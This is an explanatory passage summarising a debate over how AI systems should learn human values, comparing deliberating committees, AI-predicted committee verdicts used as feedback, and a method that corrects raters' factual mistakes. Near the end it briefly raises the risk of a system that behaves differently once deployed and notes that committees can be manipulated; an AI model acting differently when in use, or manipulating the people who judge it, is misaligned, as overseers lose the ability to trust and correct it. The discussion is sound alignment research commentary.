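Replying for the authors, Bridgers accepted that the word "accurate" may have been misleading. The claim was that people are the source of information about human values, so if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action isn't aligned with those values. Bridgers agreed that quick preference judgments can be unreliable and suggested a slower process, in which carefully selected people would discuss a series of questions and an AI would turn their answers into draft principles. The people would then criticise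 the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted their earlier statements.

Charlie agreed that people are the source but thought that making them more accurate should not be the main strategy. People's conclusions can depend on what they happen to have read or how someone framed an argument, and some people may regard their snap judgments as an important part of being human. Charlie would rather have AI learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. A sufficiently capable system could then predict what a committee would decide and use the prediction as feedback instead of convening one. Charlie added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

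In the last reply, Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the AI had learned these values correctly. Some people would have to check, though not necessarily by comparing pairs of outputs. If the predictions were accurate, people could be less involved, but they would still need to watch for changes in human values and for a system that behaves differently once it is in use.

Both sides therefore accept that values come from people, but they disagree about when a system may act on a predicted verdict without asking. Developers could compare predictions with real committees' decisions, but only on cases that a committee has considered. Even a perfect prediction would repeat the committee's mistakes, such as approving a plan because its risks are hard to see.

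People are the source of information about values, but they can be wrong about facts, such as whether a plan contains a hidden risk. Lang and Forré's approach keeps what the rater values and corrects what the rater wrongly believed. But it assumes that each feature has a fixed value to the rater, so while it could correct a verdict that rested on a factual mistake, it couldn't correct one that depended on the order in which the committee heard the arguments.
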